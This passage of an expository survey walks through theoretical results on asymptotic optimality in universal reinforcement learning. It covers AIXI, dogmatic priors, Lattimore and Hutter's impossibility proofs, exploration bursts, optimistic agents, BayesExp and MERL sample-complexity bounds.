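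Geometric discounting does not meet this condition, and two bandits show why the condition matters. In both, arm A always pays 1/2. Arm B always pays 0 in one bandit and always pays 1 in the other. Suppose the agent has pulled only arm A so far and pulls arm B at step t with probability q. Its gap is at least q(1 − γ)/2 in the bandit where B pays 0 and at least (1 − q)(1 − γ)/2 in the bandit where B pays 1. These bounds add up to (1 − γ)/2 at every t, so the gap cannot vanish in both bandits.

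An agent can nevertheless easily achieve strong asymptotic optimality for this pair by pulling arm B at step 1 and then staying with the better arm. The self-optimising property is harder to satisfy because it also covers histories in which the agent never pulled arm B.

### The conjecture about AIXI

The class of all computable environments contains these two bandits, so it has no self-optimising policy under geometric discounting, and Hutter's theorem does not apply to AIXI. In a 2004 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI would still be asymptotically optimal in this class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the conjecture as strong asymptotic optimality, but Hutter himself, writing with Lattimore, describes it as weak asymptotic optimality.

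In 2010, Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a prior fixed in advance is even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), the journal version of Orseau's work, traces the difficulty to the fact that AIXI acts, whereas a sequence predictor only observes. A predictor sees the next symbol even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

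A simple two-armed bandit shows how an agent can stop exploring. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm B either gives 0 forever, with prior weight 1/2, or gives 0 before some step k and 1 from step k on, with prior weight 2^(−(k+1)) for each positive integer k. If the agent last tested B at step s and received 0, the probability that B has improved since then or ever will is 1/(2^s + 1). If B has improved or will, pulling it now gains at most 1/2 in value. Otherwise, the pull loses (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain once the probability is below 1/11, which is the case after any test at step 4 or later that returns 0.

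While the agent pulls A, it learns nothing about B, so the probability stays the same and the agent never tests B again. If B improves after the last test, the gap is 1/2 at every step from then on, and the average gap converges to 1/2. The agent therefore fails both the weak and the strong standard, even though it weighed the expected gains and losses correctly under its own prior.

With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the same agent would return to arm B, because a single pull at step t lowers its value by at most 1/(2(t+1)), which eventually falls below the expected gain. But some computable environments give a reward only after a run of pulls that covers a fixed share of the agent's horizon, so the loss from such a run does not shrink as the horizon grows.

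### Priors that fix the agent's behaviour

Orseau's theorem holds for every prior, but it does not show how badly a Bayesian agent can do. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed "dogmatic" priors, under which AIXI follows almost any computable policy, however poor.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture ξ and adds a punishing environment. This environment behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture gives weight 1/2 to the punishing environment and ε/2 to ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

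As long as the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ make the same predictions, so their shares of the total weight stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Deviating from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because only ξ can give reward after a deviation. The agent follows π as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.9, arm B gives 0.1, π always pulls B, and ε is 0.01. The agent values a pull of arm A at less than 0.01. If it expects more than 0.01 from arm B at the start and while it learns B's reward, it pulls B forever, and its gap is 0.8 at every step. In a similar example from Leike and Hutter, the agent has to predict bits, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. This does not happen to an agent that looks only one step ahead, because later punishment does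 not affect its choice.

Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns the true value of its own policy in the limit, and that its remaining errors concern actions it never takes. More data from following the same policy would therefore not correct those errors.

Dogmatic priors are also hard to rule out formally. AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine used to measure program lengths. Requiring that programs for a standard machine need only a few extra bits to run on the reference machine would not exclude every dogmatic prior, because the machine behind one with ε = 0.01 needs only seven. Requiring short translations in the other direction too would limit the bias, but the result would then depend on the choice of standard machine.

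Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the same paper, Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that differ, some environment gives one of them a reward of 1 forever once their actions first differ, and gives the other 0 forever. Among the criteria they compare, which do not include regret, only weak asymptotic optimality is achievable, non-trivial and independent of the prior.

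### Lattimore and Hutter's proof

Orseau's result left open whether a non-Bayesian agent that explores more could converge. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable and its remaining weight Γ_t is always positive.

Let L_t be the smallest number of steps, starting at step t, that together hold at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight. In effective-horizon notation, L_t = H_t(3/4). For geometric weights with γ = 0.99, L_t is 29 for every t, and for weights 1/(t(t+1)) it is t/3, rounded up.

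The agent has two actions, "up" and "down". In the environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy always plays up and has a value of 1/2. Let π be a deterministic policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Whenever π starts a run of L_t downs at step t, it gets no reward on at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight and at most 1/2 on the rest. Its value is then at most (3/4)·(1/2) = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to converge to zero, so there is a step T from which π never again starts a full run.

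The environment ν, which has a hidden reward, is the same as μ before step T. From T on, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0 until the agent completes a full run, which means L_t downs in a row starting at some step t ≥ T. The down that completes the run gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down.

In μ, π completes no full run after T. Until π completes one in ν, it receives the same rewards there as in μ. Because π is deterministic, it takes the same action after the same history, so it behaves in ν exactly as it does in μ. It therefore never completes a run or finds the reward in ν, and its value there never exceeds 1/2.

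A policy that plays only down from a given step t ≥ T may get no reward for its first L_t − 1 downs, but these carry less than a quarter of the remaining weight. Every later down gives a reward of 1, so the policy's value, and therefore the optimal value, is more than 3/4. The gap of π in ν is then more than 1/4 at every step from T on, which contradicts the assumption that π is strongly asymptotically optimal.

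The proof also shows that π fails the weak standard in ν, because the gap exceeds 1/4 at every late step. The failure does not depend on a trap, because π could still earn the higher reward at any time by choosing down for long enough.

Computability matters only because ν has to belong to the class. A program for ν needs the constant T and a way to compute L_t, which a computable discount function provides. It does not need to simulate π, so the theorem also covers policies that no program can compute, such as AIXI. For a computable deterministic policy, a shorter argument uses an environment that runs the policy's program and rewards only the action the policy does not choose. Lattimore and Hutter think it likely that strongly optimal policies exist for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect these functions to be pathological. Their negative results still hold if discounting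 is replaced with a rule that total reward never exceeds 1.

The proof uses only μ and one version of ν for each possible T. On this small subset of the class, a deterministic policy can achieve sublinear regret in every environment even though it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal. For example, under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a full run has 29 downs. The policy plays up, except that it starts a full run at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, and if a down ever gives reward 1, it plays down forever. In μ, each run adds 14.5 to the regret, so the 15 runs in the first million steps add 217.5. In each version of ν, the policy finds the reward at the first of these runs after T, and its regret stops growing. (Lattimore and Hutter use similar bursts of exploration to reach weak optimality.) As with the powers-of-two policy, the value gap in μ does not vanish, because it is at least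 1/8 at the start of every run.

### Where the proof needs a deterministic policy

T is a fixed number because a deterministic policy produces only one history in μ. That history has a definite last step at which the policy starts a full run, and a program for ν can contain any later step as a constant. A stochastic policy can produce many histories, and the last full run may start at a different step in each, or there may be no last one.

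Take γ = 0.7. A single step then holds 30 per cent of the remaining weight, so one down after T is enough to reveal the hidden reward. Consider an agent that plays down with probability 1/t at each step t, and switches to down for good once a down pays 1. In μ its gap at step t is at most 1/(2t), which vanishes. In ν, the probability that it plays no down from step T to step N is

(1 − 1/T)·(1 − 1/(T+1))·…·(1 − 1/N) = (T − 1)/N,

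which goes to zero as N grows. For T = 1,000 it is about 0.1 per cent after a million steps. Whatever T is, the agent finds the reward with probability 1, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal in the whole family.

As with the earlier coin-tossing agents, a possible mistake counts only in proportion to its probability, while a deterministic policy's mistakes count in full.

Longer runs need more frequent exploration. With γ = 0.99, the agent has to play down 29 times in a row. If it plays down with probability 1/t, independently at each step, the probability of such a run at step t is about t^(−29). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the runs eventually stop with probability 1. If the agent uses 1/ln t instead (from step 3 on), the sum diverges and the runs never stop, while the gap in μ still vanishes. The agent then meets the strong standard, but it would take too long to find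 the reward for anyone to observe it. After a million steps, the probability that the next 29 actions are all down is about 10^(−33).

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so their policies are deterministic, but they write in their abstract that "no agent" can satisfy the strong version. They also explain the result by saying that exploration must eventually cease, which is true only of deterministic policies. Leike and Hutter later listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, without qualification. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that an agent with a bounded horizon can achieve it in all computable probabilistic environments.

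No policy, deterministic or stochastic, is self-optimising in the class of all deterministic computable environments under a computable discount function. If one were, the Bayesian agent for that class would be self-optimising too, by Hutter's 2002 theorem. This agent can be deterministic, and it would also be strongly asymptotically optimal, which the 2011 proof rules out.

### A smaller example with noisy arms

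The up/down proof needs infinitely many environments because the agent must not know when a test stops being useful. If rewards are noisy, two environments are enough. The following argument has the same structure as the up/down proof but is not in Lattimore and Hutter's paper.

Each arm is a Bernoulli arm, which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Discounting is geometric. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 in both bandits, while arm B has a mean of 0.4 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Suppose a deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both bandits.

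In the first bandit, the gap is at least 0.2·(1 − γ) whenever the policy is about to pull arm B. This bound is the same at every step, so with probability 1 the policy pulls B only finitely often. Therefore, some finite history h occurs with positive probability and has a positive probability of being followed by no more pulls of B.

The history h also has a positive probability in the second bandit, because both rewards of arm B are possible there. If h contains ten pulls of B with four successes, it is about 2 per cent (2^4/3^6) as likely in the second bandit as in the first. Until it pulls B again, the policy sees only rewards from arm A, which behaves identically in both bandits, so the chance that it never returns to B after h is the same in both. In the second bandit, the policy therefore has a positive probability of never pulling the better arm again, which leaves a gap of 0.2 at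 every later step. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, which requires convergence with probability 1.

An agent that pulls the apparently worse arm with probability 1/t avoids both problems. It explores less often than the earlier agent, which used probability 1/√t, and its value gap vanishes for the same reasons. Leike mentions this kind of exploration as an easy way to get asymptotically close to optimal in bandits.

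That is true of the value gap, but the agent's regret can be large. If early bad luck makes arm B look worse than A in the second bandit, the agent tests B only about 14 times in a million steps. The probability that it still ranks the arms wrongly at step t falls only as t^(−0.1), so its expected regret over m steps grows roughly as m^0.9. Lai and Robbins showed that logarithmic regret is possible for such arms.

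### Finite classes and optimistic agents

The 2011 theorem does not apply to finite classes. If the family of up/down environments contains only finitely many versions of ν, the agent can wait until the largest T has passed, play *down* for one full run, and then know which action is better.

A Bayesian agent can fail to be asymptotically optimal even when the class of environments is finite. Suppose the class consists of the two bandits where arm A pays 1/2 and arm B always pays either 0 or 1, and the agent gives a prior weight of 1 per cent to the bandit where B pays 1. With γ = 0.9, it never tries arm B, because the expected gain of 0.005 is about a tenth of the expected loss.

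Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) replaced the weighted average with the best case. Among the environments consistent with its history, their agent picks the one with the highest achievable value and follows the optimal policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent discards it and picks again. They proved that, for any finite class of deterministic environments and geometric discounting, the agent's value gap is exactly zero from some step on.

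In a finite class, the agent can discard environments only finitely often. After the last discard, its chosen environment ν* predicts every reward correctly, so the agent obtains the value ν* predicts. That value is the highest among all consistent environments, including the true one, so it is at least the true optimum. The agent therefore acts optimally from then on, even if it never identifies the true environment.

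The proof also bounds the number of bad steps. If ν* survives for the next effective horizon, the agent's gap is at most ε. The gap can therefore exceed ε only within one horizon before the agent discards an environment. With n environments in the class, the number of such steps is at most

n · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

For ten environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 4,600 steps, whichever environment is true. Asymptotic optimality alone gives no such uniform guarantee. But the bound does not limit regret. In the heaven-and-hell pair, which is a finite class of deterministic environments, the gap is zero from step 2 on, even though an agent in hell loses a reward at every step.

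Sunehag and Hutter's result is weaker for finite classes of stochastic environments. An unlikely observation rarely rules out an environment completely, so the agent discards an environment when its probability for the history falls below a fraction z of the highest in the class. For a class of n environments, the gap eventually stays below any given ε > 0 with probability at least 1 − z(n − 1), which is 99 per cent for two environments and z = 0.01. A smaller z makes failure less likely, but the example with noisy arms shows that no deterministic policy can always reduce the probability of failure to zero.

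In an infinite class, optimism can fail completely. Suppose the optimistic agent's class contains μ and all versions of ν, with γ = 0.99. The agent starts by playing down, because this has a value of about 0.75 in the version with T = 1. After 29 downs without a reward, it discards this version, but the version with T = 2 now predicts a reward of 1 for the next down. When that reward does not come, the version with T = 3 predicts it one step later. If μ is the true environment, the agent plays down forever, earns nothing and has a gap of 1/2 at every step.

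## Optimal on average: exploration in bursts and the limit set by far-sightedness, 2011

Weak asymptotic optimality permits infinitely many mistakes, each as bad as the environment allows, as long as the share of time the agent spends on them goes to zero. Suppose an agent starts a stretch of poor actions at every time step that is a power of two. If each stretch lasts 29 steps, they take up less than 0.1 per cent of the first million steps and an ever smaller share after that. If each stretch instead lasts a tenth as long as all the time before it, the average gap does not converge to zero.

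Exploration therefore has to last long enough to find what the agent is missing, but be brief enough that its effect on average performance vanishes over time. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that a policy can do both in the class of all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting, but not under the weights 1/(k(k+1)). They found this dependence on the discount function surprising. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) still describes the weak standard as the only non-trivial and non-subjective criterion known for general environments, although Leike and colleagues had by then shown that an agent can be asymptotically optimal in mean.

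### An agent that explores in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a fixed list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, … of all deterministic computable environments. It has two actions, though the construction works for any finite number. At each step n, the agent has probability 1/n of starting a burst of exploration that lasts log n steps. During a burst, it picks each action by tossing a fair coin. Outside the bursts, it finds the first environment in the list that fits the whole history and takes the action that would be optimal there.

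The expected number of bursts in the first million steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about 14. With natural logarithms, the expected exploration time is the sum of (log n)/n, which is close to

(log 1,000,000)²/2 = 13.8²/2 ≈ 95 steps.

This is about 0.01 per cent of the agent's life so far. After a trillion steps the total is still only about 380.

For example, take γ = 0.7 and an environment in which *up* always gives a reward of 1/2, while *down* gives 0 before step 1,000 and 1 from then on. Suppose the first environment in the agent's list is the one where *down* always gives 0. The agent then plays *up* except during bursts. After step 1,000, it has an even chance of starting a new burst by about step 2,000. Bursts around then last about seven steps, so they almost always include at least one *down*. The reward of 1 rules out the first environment, and the agent moves on to one consistent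 with that reward.

If the list runs from simple environments to complex ones, Lattimore and Hutter expect the agent to behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. They also think AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in the same way, but they leave the proof open. Sunehag and Hutter mention an earlier agent that explores in bursts, which Ryabko and Hutter published in 2008, but its guarantee covers only environments with a restrictive value-preservation property.

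### Why the agent succeeds under geometric discounting

From some step on, the agent keeps the same model ν. An environment that has made one wrong prediction never fits the history again, so the agent only moves down the list. It cannot move past the true environment μ, which always fits the history. The model ν may still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried.

Suppose the optimal policy for ν keeps falling short in μ, so that the running average of its gap is at least ε infinitely often, for some ε > 0. Call a step an error step if the gap there is at least ε/2. Since no gap exceeds 1, the average can reach ε only if error steps make up at least a fraction ε/2 of all steps so far.

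With probability 1, the agent starts infinitely many bursts at error steps. Take any step m and a much later step N by which a fraction ε/2 of all steps have been error steps. Nearly all of these lie between m and N, and each has a probability of at least 1/N of starting a burst, so they add nearly ε/2 to the expected number of bursts. The same happens between N and some still later step, and so on, so the probabilities have an infinite sum. This is enough to prove the claim because the coin toss at each step is independent of everything before it.

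If the errors came only at the powers of two, the sum of 1/n over those times would be 2, so the agent might never start a burst at any of the later ones. Such errors can go unnoticed forever, but they are too rare to affect the average.

Let h be large enough that rewards more than h steps ahead carry too little weight to account for a gap of ε/2. Under geometric discounting, the same h works at every time step. At an error step, ν must make a wrong prediction within the next h steps, either about the actions optimal in ν or about those optimal in μ. If ν predicted the results of both plans correctly, the values it assigns them would be almost correct, and the plan optimal in ν could not be so much worse than the other.

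A model that overestimates the value of its own plan is eventually ruled out, because the agent usually follows that plan and sees that the prediction was wrong. Only a model that undervalues the better plan can survive without exploration. To refute it, the agent needs a burst of at least h steps in which its coin tosses happen to match the optimal actions. Bursts that start at step n last log n steps, so they are eventually long enough, and each then succeeds with probability at least 2^(−h). Because this bound does not shrink with time and there are infinitely many bursts, one of them succeeds with probability 1 and rules out ν. That contradicts the assumption that ν was the final model, so the optimal policy for ν must be optimal in μ on average.

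(Lattimore and Hutter's lemma at this point mentions only wrong predictions about the optimal actions. As printed, it fails for a model that promises too much from its own plan, but ordinary play fills the hole.)

The agent also has to follow ν's plan nearly all the time. A burst lowers the value while it lasts and for up to one effective horizon beforehand, because the proof treats the coin tosses as already settled. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so the 14 or so bursts in the first million steps affect at most about 6,700 steps, or 0.7 per cent. In the first billion steps, bursts affect at most about 10,000, or 0.001 per cent. The share of affected steps goes to zero, so the average gap does too.

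The theorem gives no rate, and the agent can be extremely slow. With γ = 0.99, reaching a hidden reward in the up/down environments can require 29 *downs* in a row. If the agent tosses a fair coin, it needs on average about 2^30 tosses, or about a billion, to produce such a run. It has made only (log n)²/2 tosses by step n, so it reaches a billion at a step number with about 20,000 digits.

The bursts also don't depend on the agent's model. If a single wrong action can trap the agent at any time, it will almost certainly take that action within the first million steps and still count as weakly optimal.

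### Why single exploratory steps are not enough

If the agent explored one step at a time, with probability 1/n at step n, it would eventually stop taking even two exploratory steps in a row, for the same reason that the runs of 29 *downs* stop in the earlier coin-tossing example. It would then miss any reward that it could find only by leaving its usual plan for more than one step.

Leike gives an example in which the agent has to explore for an entire effective horizon, H_t(ε) steps. A safe action always gives a reward of ε/2. The other action gives no reward for H_t(ε) steps and can then lead to a reward of 1, but only if the path to it has opened. The class contains one environment for each step at which the path might open and one in which it never does. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent has to give up the safe reward for 459 steps to learn whether the path is open. If it is closed,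 the agent has to check again later, because the path may have opened since.

The same example works for smaller values of ε, which require longer checks, so bursts of any fixed length would fail in some environments. The length log n grows without bound, so it eventually covers the horizon for every ε, while the total exploration time remains tiny.

Optimality requires long runs of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter write that it requires bursts, but an agent that explores for single steps with probability 1/log n, as in the earlier example, also produces long runs often enough to refute a model with a persistent error. Bursts produce these runs with less exploration overall. In the first million steps, the agent with bursts explores 95 times, compared with about 78,600 for the single-step agent.

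### Replacing the coin tosses with a fixed sequence

Lattimore and Hutter's agent uses coin tosses, but a deterministic policy can achieve the same result.

The agent could make all its coin tosses before step 1 and write the results in an infinite table, with one row for when bursts start and another for which actions to take in them. Once the table is complete, the agent is deterministic. For each environment, the tables with which the agent fails have a total probability of zero. The class contains only countably many environments, so the tables with which the agent fails in at least one of them also have a total probability of zero. Almost every table therefore gives a deterministic policy that is weakly optimal in the whole class.

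Lattimore and Hutter take a more specific approach and fill the table with Martin-Löf random sequences. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test in a very broad family that programs can describe. For a fair coin, a sequence fails if its share of heads does not converge to one half, or if after some point it contains no run of 29 heads. A Martin-Löf random sequence is fixed, yet it has all the typical properties of coin tosses that the proof uses. Lattimore and Hutter call the argument delicate and warn that it may not extend to stochastic environments.

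This policy meets only the weak standard, so it is consistent with the 2011 theorem against deterministic policies. In the up/down environment without a hidden reward, with γ = 0.99, the table produces infinitely many bursts with 29 *downs* in a row, and each of these bursts brings the gap back to at least 1/8. The gap therefore does not converge to zero, but the share of time spent around the bursts converges to zero.

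An environment that contained the whole table could defeat this policy by opening a path to a higher reward only when no burst was due. But every environment in the class is a finite program, so it can store only finitely many entries of the table, and no program can compute the rest of a Martin-Löf random sequence from them.

### Why no program can run a weakly optimal policy

A computable deterministic policy π has no such protection, because the class contains an environment that runs π's program and rewards only the action π does not choose. The best policy in that environment gets a reward of 1 at every step, while π always gets 0. The average gap of π is therefore 1, the largest possible, and its regret after m steps is m. This holds under every discount function.

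Lattimore and Hutter's agent escapes because no program can compute its policy. No program can supply the random bits it uses or carry out its search for the first environment that fits the history. The search needs a list of exactly the computable environments, and no program can produce one because that would require telling in general which programs always produce an answer and which run forever on some histories.

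Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random bits could be weakly optimal, though they considered it unlikely. A small change to the hostile environment supports their guess. If a program can compute the agent's probability of taking each action after every history, an environment can run that program and reward only an action whose probability is at most 0.6. At every step, the agent then earns at most 0.6 on average, at least 0.4 less than the best policy, which earns 1.

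How much this matters depends on the environments the agent is likely to meet. The hostile environment contains a copy of the agent's policy, so it is about as complex as the policy, and most of the world is not built to defeat a particular agent. Lattimore and Hutter add that the problem becomes more serious if the environment contains another learner, since the agent and the other learner could each gain from being the more complex of the two.

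The difficulty disappears for smaller classes. If a program can list all the environments in the class, and each is computable, a computer with a source of random bits can run Lattimore and Hutter's agent. Their example is the class of finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. This class is large, but it does not contain the hostile environment for the agent that learns in it.

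For general environments, Leike later constructed a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning that a program can guess each action repeatedly and eventually settle on the right one. No general procedure can determine when the guesses have settled, so this does not give a usable algorithm either.

### When a test takes as long as the agent's past

Lattimore and Hutter's third negative result is that under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The weight remaining from step t is 1/t, so the next t steps hold exactly half of it. A reward that arrives only after t steps of exploration can still be worth having, so the agent cannot ignore it. But exploring for that long doubles the number of steps the agent has taken.

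The proof again uses two environments. In μ, *up* always pays 1/2 and *down* always pays 1/4, so the best policy always plays *up*. Call t *downs* in a row, from step t to step 2t − 1, a full test. If a deterministic policy π begins a full test at step 1,000, it plays *down* until step 1,999. At step s of the test, the remaining *downs* hold a fraction 1 − s/2,000 of the remaining weight, and each costs 1/4. The gap is therefore at least

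(1/4)·(1 − s/2,000),

which is 1/8 at step 1,000 and 1/16 at step 1,500. The 500 steps from 1,000 to 1,499 make up a quarter of the first 2,000 steps, and each has a gap of more than 1/16. They alone raise the average gap over the first 2,000 steps to more than 1/64.

The same calculation applies to a full test at any other step. If π carried out infinitely many full tests in μ, its average gap would be at least 1/64 infinitely often, and π would not be weakly optimal. Therefore, π must carry out no full tests in μ from some step T onward.

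The second environment, ν, is identical to μ until the agent completes a full test that began at step T or later. After that, every *down* pays 1. (The printed definition of ν appears to swap *up* and *down* in the payoffs before the test is complete, but the calculation that follows requires the version given here.) A program can compute ν because T is a fixed number.

As in the proof against strong optimality, π behaves in ν exactly as it does in μ. It never completes a full test after T, so it never earns more than 1/2 per step. A policy that plays only *down* from some step t ≥ T earns 1/4 on the first half of the remaining weight and 1 on the second half. Its value is

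(1/2)·(1/4) + (1/2)·1 = 5/8.

The gap of π in ν is at least 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8 at every step from T on. The average gap therefore cannot fall below 1/8 in the limit, so π fails the weak standard in ν.

Under geometric discounting, a policy could carry out infinitely many adequate tests because each took a fixed number of steps. Here the number of steps an adequate test needs grows in proportion to the agent's age. Testing less often does not help, because each full test raises the average gap again, however rare the tests are. The proof uses no observations apart from rewards, so Lattimore and Hutter remark that their counterexamples also apply to bandits, in the broad sense of problems where the agent sees only rewards, although the payoffs here depend on past actions, unlike those of an ordinary bandit.

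Leike stresses that the result holds only for deterministic policies, and an agent that acts randomly can escape it in this family of environments. Suppose the agent starts a test at every step 2^k and, after each step s of the test, gives up with probability (log₂ k)/s. The probability that it completes a full test is then about 1/k. The sum of 1/k diverges, so the agent completes infinitely many tests with probability 1, and in ν it eventually finds the higher reward.

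In μ, this agent's gap goes to zero because, even in the middle of a test, the agent is likely to give up soon, and the rest of the test takes up only about 1/(1 + log₂ k) of the remaining weight on average. Yet on almost every history, the agent has infinitely many moments when it has just spent half its life on a test. The example covers only this one family. For the class of all computable environments, Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal.

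### Between a fixed horizon and a linear one

The two 2011 theorems cover a constant horizon and one that grows in proportion to t. Lattimore and Hutter expected the impossibility proof to extend to other computable discount functions whose horizon is at least a fixed fraction of t for infinitely many t. Lattimore later proved a general version. In Leike's statement of it, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments if, for some ε > 0, H_t(ε) does not grow more slowly than t.

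They did expect their agent to work for horizons of up to order log t if its bursts were longer or more frequent. Even this is doubtful, because the agent explores at random. If it needs one particular sequence of 2·log t actions, a burst of coin tosses produces that sequence with probability about t^(−1.4). The sum of these probabilities over all t is finite, so the agent would find the right sequence only finitely often, even if it started a burst at every step.

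The problem is plainer with the weights exp(−√t)/√t. At step 10,000, the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 940 steps, and a burst of log t steps lasts nine. Bursts as long as the horizon, started with probability 1/t, would still take up a vanishing share of the agent's life. But 940 coin tosses match a given sequence with a probability of about 10^(−283), so an agent with this horizon has to choose its exploratory actions by what it can learn from them, as Lattimore's later agent BayesExp does.

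## Random environments: information-seeking agents and Thompson sampling, 2012 to 2016

The agent that Lattimore and Hutter built in 2011 drops a model after one wrong prediction, which works only if environments are deterministic. When rewards and observations are partly random, almost any single observation is compatible with almost any model. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 according to one model and 0.4 according to another. Ten pulls with six successes favour the first model by a factor of only 1.5², or 2.25. After 100 pulls with 60 successes, the factor is about 3,300, but the second model is still possible.

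In a bandit, the agent could count successes. A general environment may depend on the whole history, which never repeats, so the agent may have nothing to count. It can still apply Bayes' rule, because every model assigns a probability to the whole history. The agent therefore keeps a posterior over the models, the same weights w_ν(h) that AIXI uses.

A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 implies that the Bayesian mixture's predictions of everything that follows from the agent's own policy converge to the truth with probability 1. The theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes, so AIXI can stay wrong about them forever. An agent can avoid this by planning its actions to gain information, or by acting on a model drawn at random from the posterior.

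### Exploring when there is enough to learn

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his thesis of 2013, is a Bayesian agent with planned bursts of exploration. For a policy π and a history h, its expected information gain is

G(π, h) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) · KL(ν, ξ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model ν and those of the mixture ξ for the next effective horizon, if the agent follows π. Pure noise brings no information in this sense. If all models agree that a coin is fair, the divergence is zero, however unpredictable the tosses.

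At each step BayesExp finds the policy with the highest information gain. If the gain exceeds a threshold ε_t, the agent follows that policy for H_t(ε_t) steps; otherwise it takes the action AIXI would take. The threshold falls to zero over time.

In the earlier pair of bandits, where arm B's reward is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other, a purely Bayesian agent never tries B because its prior gives only 1 per cent weight to the bandit where the reward is 1. One pull of B would reveal which bandit is the true one, an expected information gain of 0.056 nats. With ε_t = 1/√t, BayesExp pulls B at step 319 and then has nothing left to learn.

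The agent spends little time exploring because it can gain only a limited amount of information. It expects to gain at most the entropy of its prior, which is ln 10, or about 2.3, for ten equally likely models. Each model has a prior weight of 0.1, so the expected total under the true model is at most ten times as high, or about 23. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, the agent explores at most about 2,300 times on average.

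With a falling threshold the number of bursts can be infinite. But if the prior has finite entropy, the information gains that trigger the bursts add up to a finite total I with probability 1. By step t the agent has started at most I/ε_t bursts, and if the horizon never shrinks, the share of time it has spent on them is at most

I · H_t(ε_t) / (ε_t · t).

This goes to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than t and the threshold falls slowly enough.

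Outside the bursts, no policy has an information gain above ε_t, so the true environment μ and the mixture assign similar probabilities to the outcomes of any policy. If μ has a posterior weight of 0.5 and ε_t is 0.0001, the divergence between μ and the mixture is at most 0.0002. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they assign to any event within the horizon then differ by at most 0.01. The best policy for the mixture therefore has a value in μ within 0.02 of the best policy for μ, apart from rewards beyond the horizon.

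BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in countable classes of random environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, a result that Leike and colleagues credit to Lattimore's thesis. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, omits the condition on the horizon. The condition matters because BayesExp is deterministic, and no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments when the horizon grows in proportion to time.

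When the horizon grows like √t, exploring by choosing actions at random is hopeless, but BayesExp can identify an informative sequence of actions and carry it out on the first attempt.

### Bounding the number of bad steps

None of this gives a date by which the agent will be good. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a finite bound by restricting the class to N environments, which can otherwise be arbitrary. Discounting is geometric. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which their algorithm is more than ε below the optimal value is at most of order

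N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ))),

up to lower-order logarithmic factors. Values in this formula are not normalised and run up to 1/(1 − γ). If ε instead refers to values between 0 and 1, the bound becomes N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log²(N/(δε)). It then has a simple reading. Each of the N models may need about 1/ε² tests, and each test lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

The algorithm, MERL, keeps a list of plausible models. At each step it looks for the two models whose predictions differ most about the value of some policy that is optimal for a model on the list. If the difference is large enough, MERL follows that policy for one effective horizon and compares the reward it collects with both predictions. If the true environment is on the list, the true value must lie between the two predictions, so at least one of them is clearly wrong on average. MERL adds up each model's errors over many such tests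 and removes the model once the sum is too large to be chance. When the predictions of all remaining models are close enough, it acts optimally for the first one.

Lattimore and colleagues also give a class of bandit-like environments in which every algorithm needs about N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) steps, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound extends to an infinite class if the class can be divided into finitely many groups so that, after any history, the value of any policy differs by at most ε between environments in the same group. The number of groups then replaces N. The class of all computable environments cannot be divided this way, and no algorithm has a finite bound for it.

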